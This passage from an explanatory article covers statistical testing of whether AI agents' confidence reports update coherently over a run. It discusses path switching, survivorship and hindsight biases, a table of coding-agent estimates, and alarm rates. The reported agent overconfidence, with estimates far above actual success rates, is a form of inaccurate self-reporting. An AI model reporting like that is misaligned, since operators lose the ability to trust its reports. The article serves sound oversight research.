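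Halfway through a run, confidence was a poor guide to which runs would succeed, but by the end it was a good one. This pattern is not evidence of incoherence, because a coherent agent may learn little until late in a search, but it makes high confidence at the halfway point hard to justify.

### When the claim changes

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early reports to what they call path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. They argue that early confidence reflects a search direction the agent later gives up. If so, the reports before and after a switch concern different claims, and the martingale property doesn't apply across the switch.

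The tester should therefore fix the wording at the start, as Hathidara did by asking for the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The wording should also define success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent can retry a failed tool call, one failed step does not determine the final result. "This call will work" and "the task will succeed" need separate belief paths.

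A tester who tries to repair an old record by deleting the change at each switch could make a coherent agent appear to drift upward. Agents probably switch after disappointing results, so the deletions would remove mostly bad news.

### Unfinished runs and hindsight

Some runs hit a limit on time or money before anyone knows the answer. The movement cutoffs still apply to these runs, and the betting test ends with whatever wealth the tester has at that point. Leaving out unfinished runs can bias the results. If an agent tends to run out of time on tasks that are going badly, the finished runs will contain too much good news.

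Selecting long runs causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent's belief starts at 50% and after ten steps is either 90% or 10%. The agent soon finishes if its belief is 90% but keeps searching if it is 10%. A tester who keeps only the long runs therefore sees a predictable fall of 40 points. Li and colleagues' analysis of progress used only runs of at least 11 steps, which was reasonable for their purpose but would be unsafe for a coherence test.

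Measuring progress as a fraction of the whole run also uses hindsight, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of success, equally likely to come at any of 100 steps, and stop as soon as it succeeds. If the agent is coherent, its belief that it will succeed falls slightly after each step without success. That belief averages about 45% a quarter of the way through its runs and 29% three quarters of the way through. It falls between those two points in nearly every run, and the rises that balance the falls come only at the end.

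This complicates a result about coding agents from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three models 100 programming tasks. At three points in each run, an assessor built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
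| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Claude's estimates fell in 97% of its runs, and by similar amounts whether or not the run succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Much of the fall may be a correction of early overconfidence, though the estimates ended below Claude's success rate. Some of it could also come from measuring by fraction of the run. After the runs ended, assessors who saw only the finished code put Claude's chance of success at 61% on average. They had different information, so their figure can't be treated as Claude's next estimate, but it is a reason for testers to keep measuring past 75% of the run. Asking at fixed step numbers and at the end of every run would show how much of the fall is real drift.

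Comparing averages at fixed step numbers can also mislead, since the runs that reach step 100 differ from those that reached step 10. Hathidara found that a predictor could distinguish successful from failed attempts fairly well using only the step number and the length of the model's output. The tester should compare each run with its own earlier reports, not with an average that includes runs that have since ended.

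### When the reports change the outcome

An agent's plans can affect whether it succeeds, but this causes no problem if its estimated probability of success accounts for them. A problem can arise when someone else acts on the probabilities it reports. For example, one method that Li and colleagues tested pauses the agent to rethink its plan whenever its confidence drops below 80%. If such help works and the agent's estimates don't account for it, they will rise predictably after low reports. The tester would then mistake the effect of the help for a fault in the agent's updating.

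If the tester tells the agent about the rule in advance, the agent can account for the help. Otherwise, the tester can stop the test at the first intervention, which is fair as long as the decision to intervene depends only on reports the tester has already counted.

### Several claims and many runs

A single run can provide belief paths for many claims, such as which component contains a bug and whether the repair will pass its checks. One surprising error message may change all of them at once. If ten paths move exactly together, treating them as independent multiplies Z by the square root of ten, so an unremarkable Z of 1 becomes about 3.2, which looks like strong evidence. Hathidara notes the related mistake of treating the steps of one run as separate successes or failures when they all share the same outcome.

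Ramdas and colleagues explain that a tester can always average the wealth from several bets, even if they are closely related, but can multiply it only if the bets are independent or each is fair given the results of the earlier ones. If bets on ten related claims each turn $1 into $3, the evidence is worth the average, $3, rather than the product, $59,049.

Running many tests at once also produces false alarms. A tester who monitors 100 coherent agents, each at the 5% level, should expect up to five. Shafer illustrates the problem with a scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 tests and wins $20 on the last one, which only breaks even. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 runs at 5%, the tester would have to wait until a run's wealth reached $2,000 before raising an alarm.

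### One alarm and a hundred runs

Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 in a single bet might merit attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) also treats wealth above 100 as decisive. By these standards, $20 is a good reason to examine a run more closely, but it is not conclusive evidence against the agent.

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common incoherence is. Suppose 2% of runs are incoherent and the test catches 60% of them. In 1,000 runs, the tester gets 12 correct alarms and as many as 49 false ones, so only about one alarm in five may be correct. The sensible response to an alarm therefore takes little effort. The operator can take fresh readings, check whether the claim has changed, read the part of the run where the wealth grew, and delay any major decision that depends on the latest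 report.

A hundred runs can reveal a fault that no single run would show. If the bet typically earns 5% per run, carrying the money from one independent run to the next turns $1 into about $131 over 100 runs. A coherent belief can fall from 58% to 17% about half the time, so one such fall is little evidence of incoherence. But an average fall of that size over 100 independent tasks would be more than eight standard errors from zero, provided the tester had fixed the reporting times in advance.

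Such a result justifies changing how the operator uses every report from that model on that kind of task. For example, once outcomes show which reports are wrong, the operator can correct early estimates for the usual drift. The result doesn't show which of the hundred runs went wrong, and it may not hold if the model, prompt or type of task changes.
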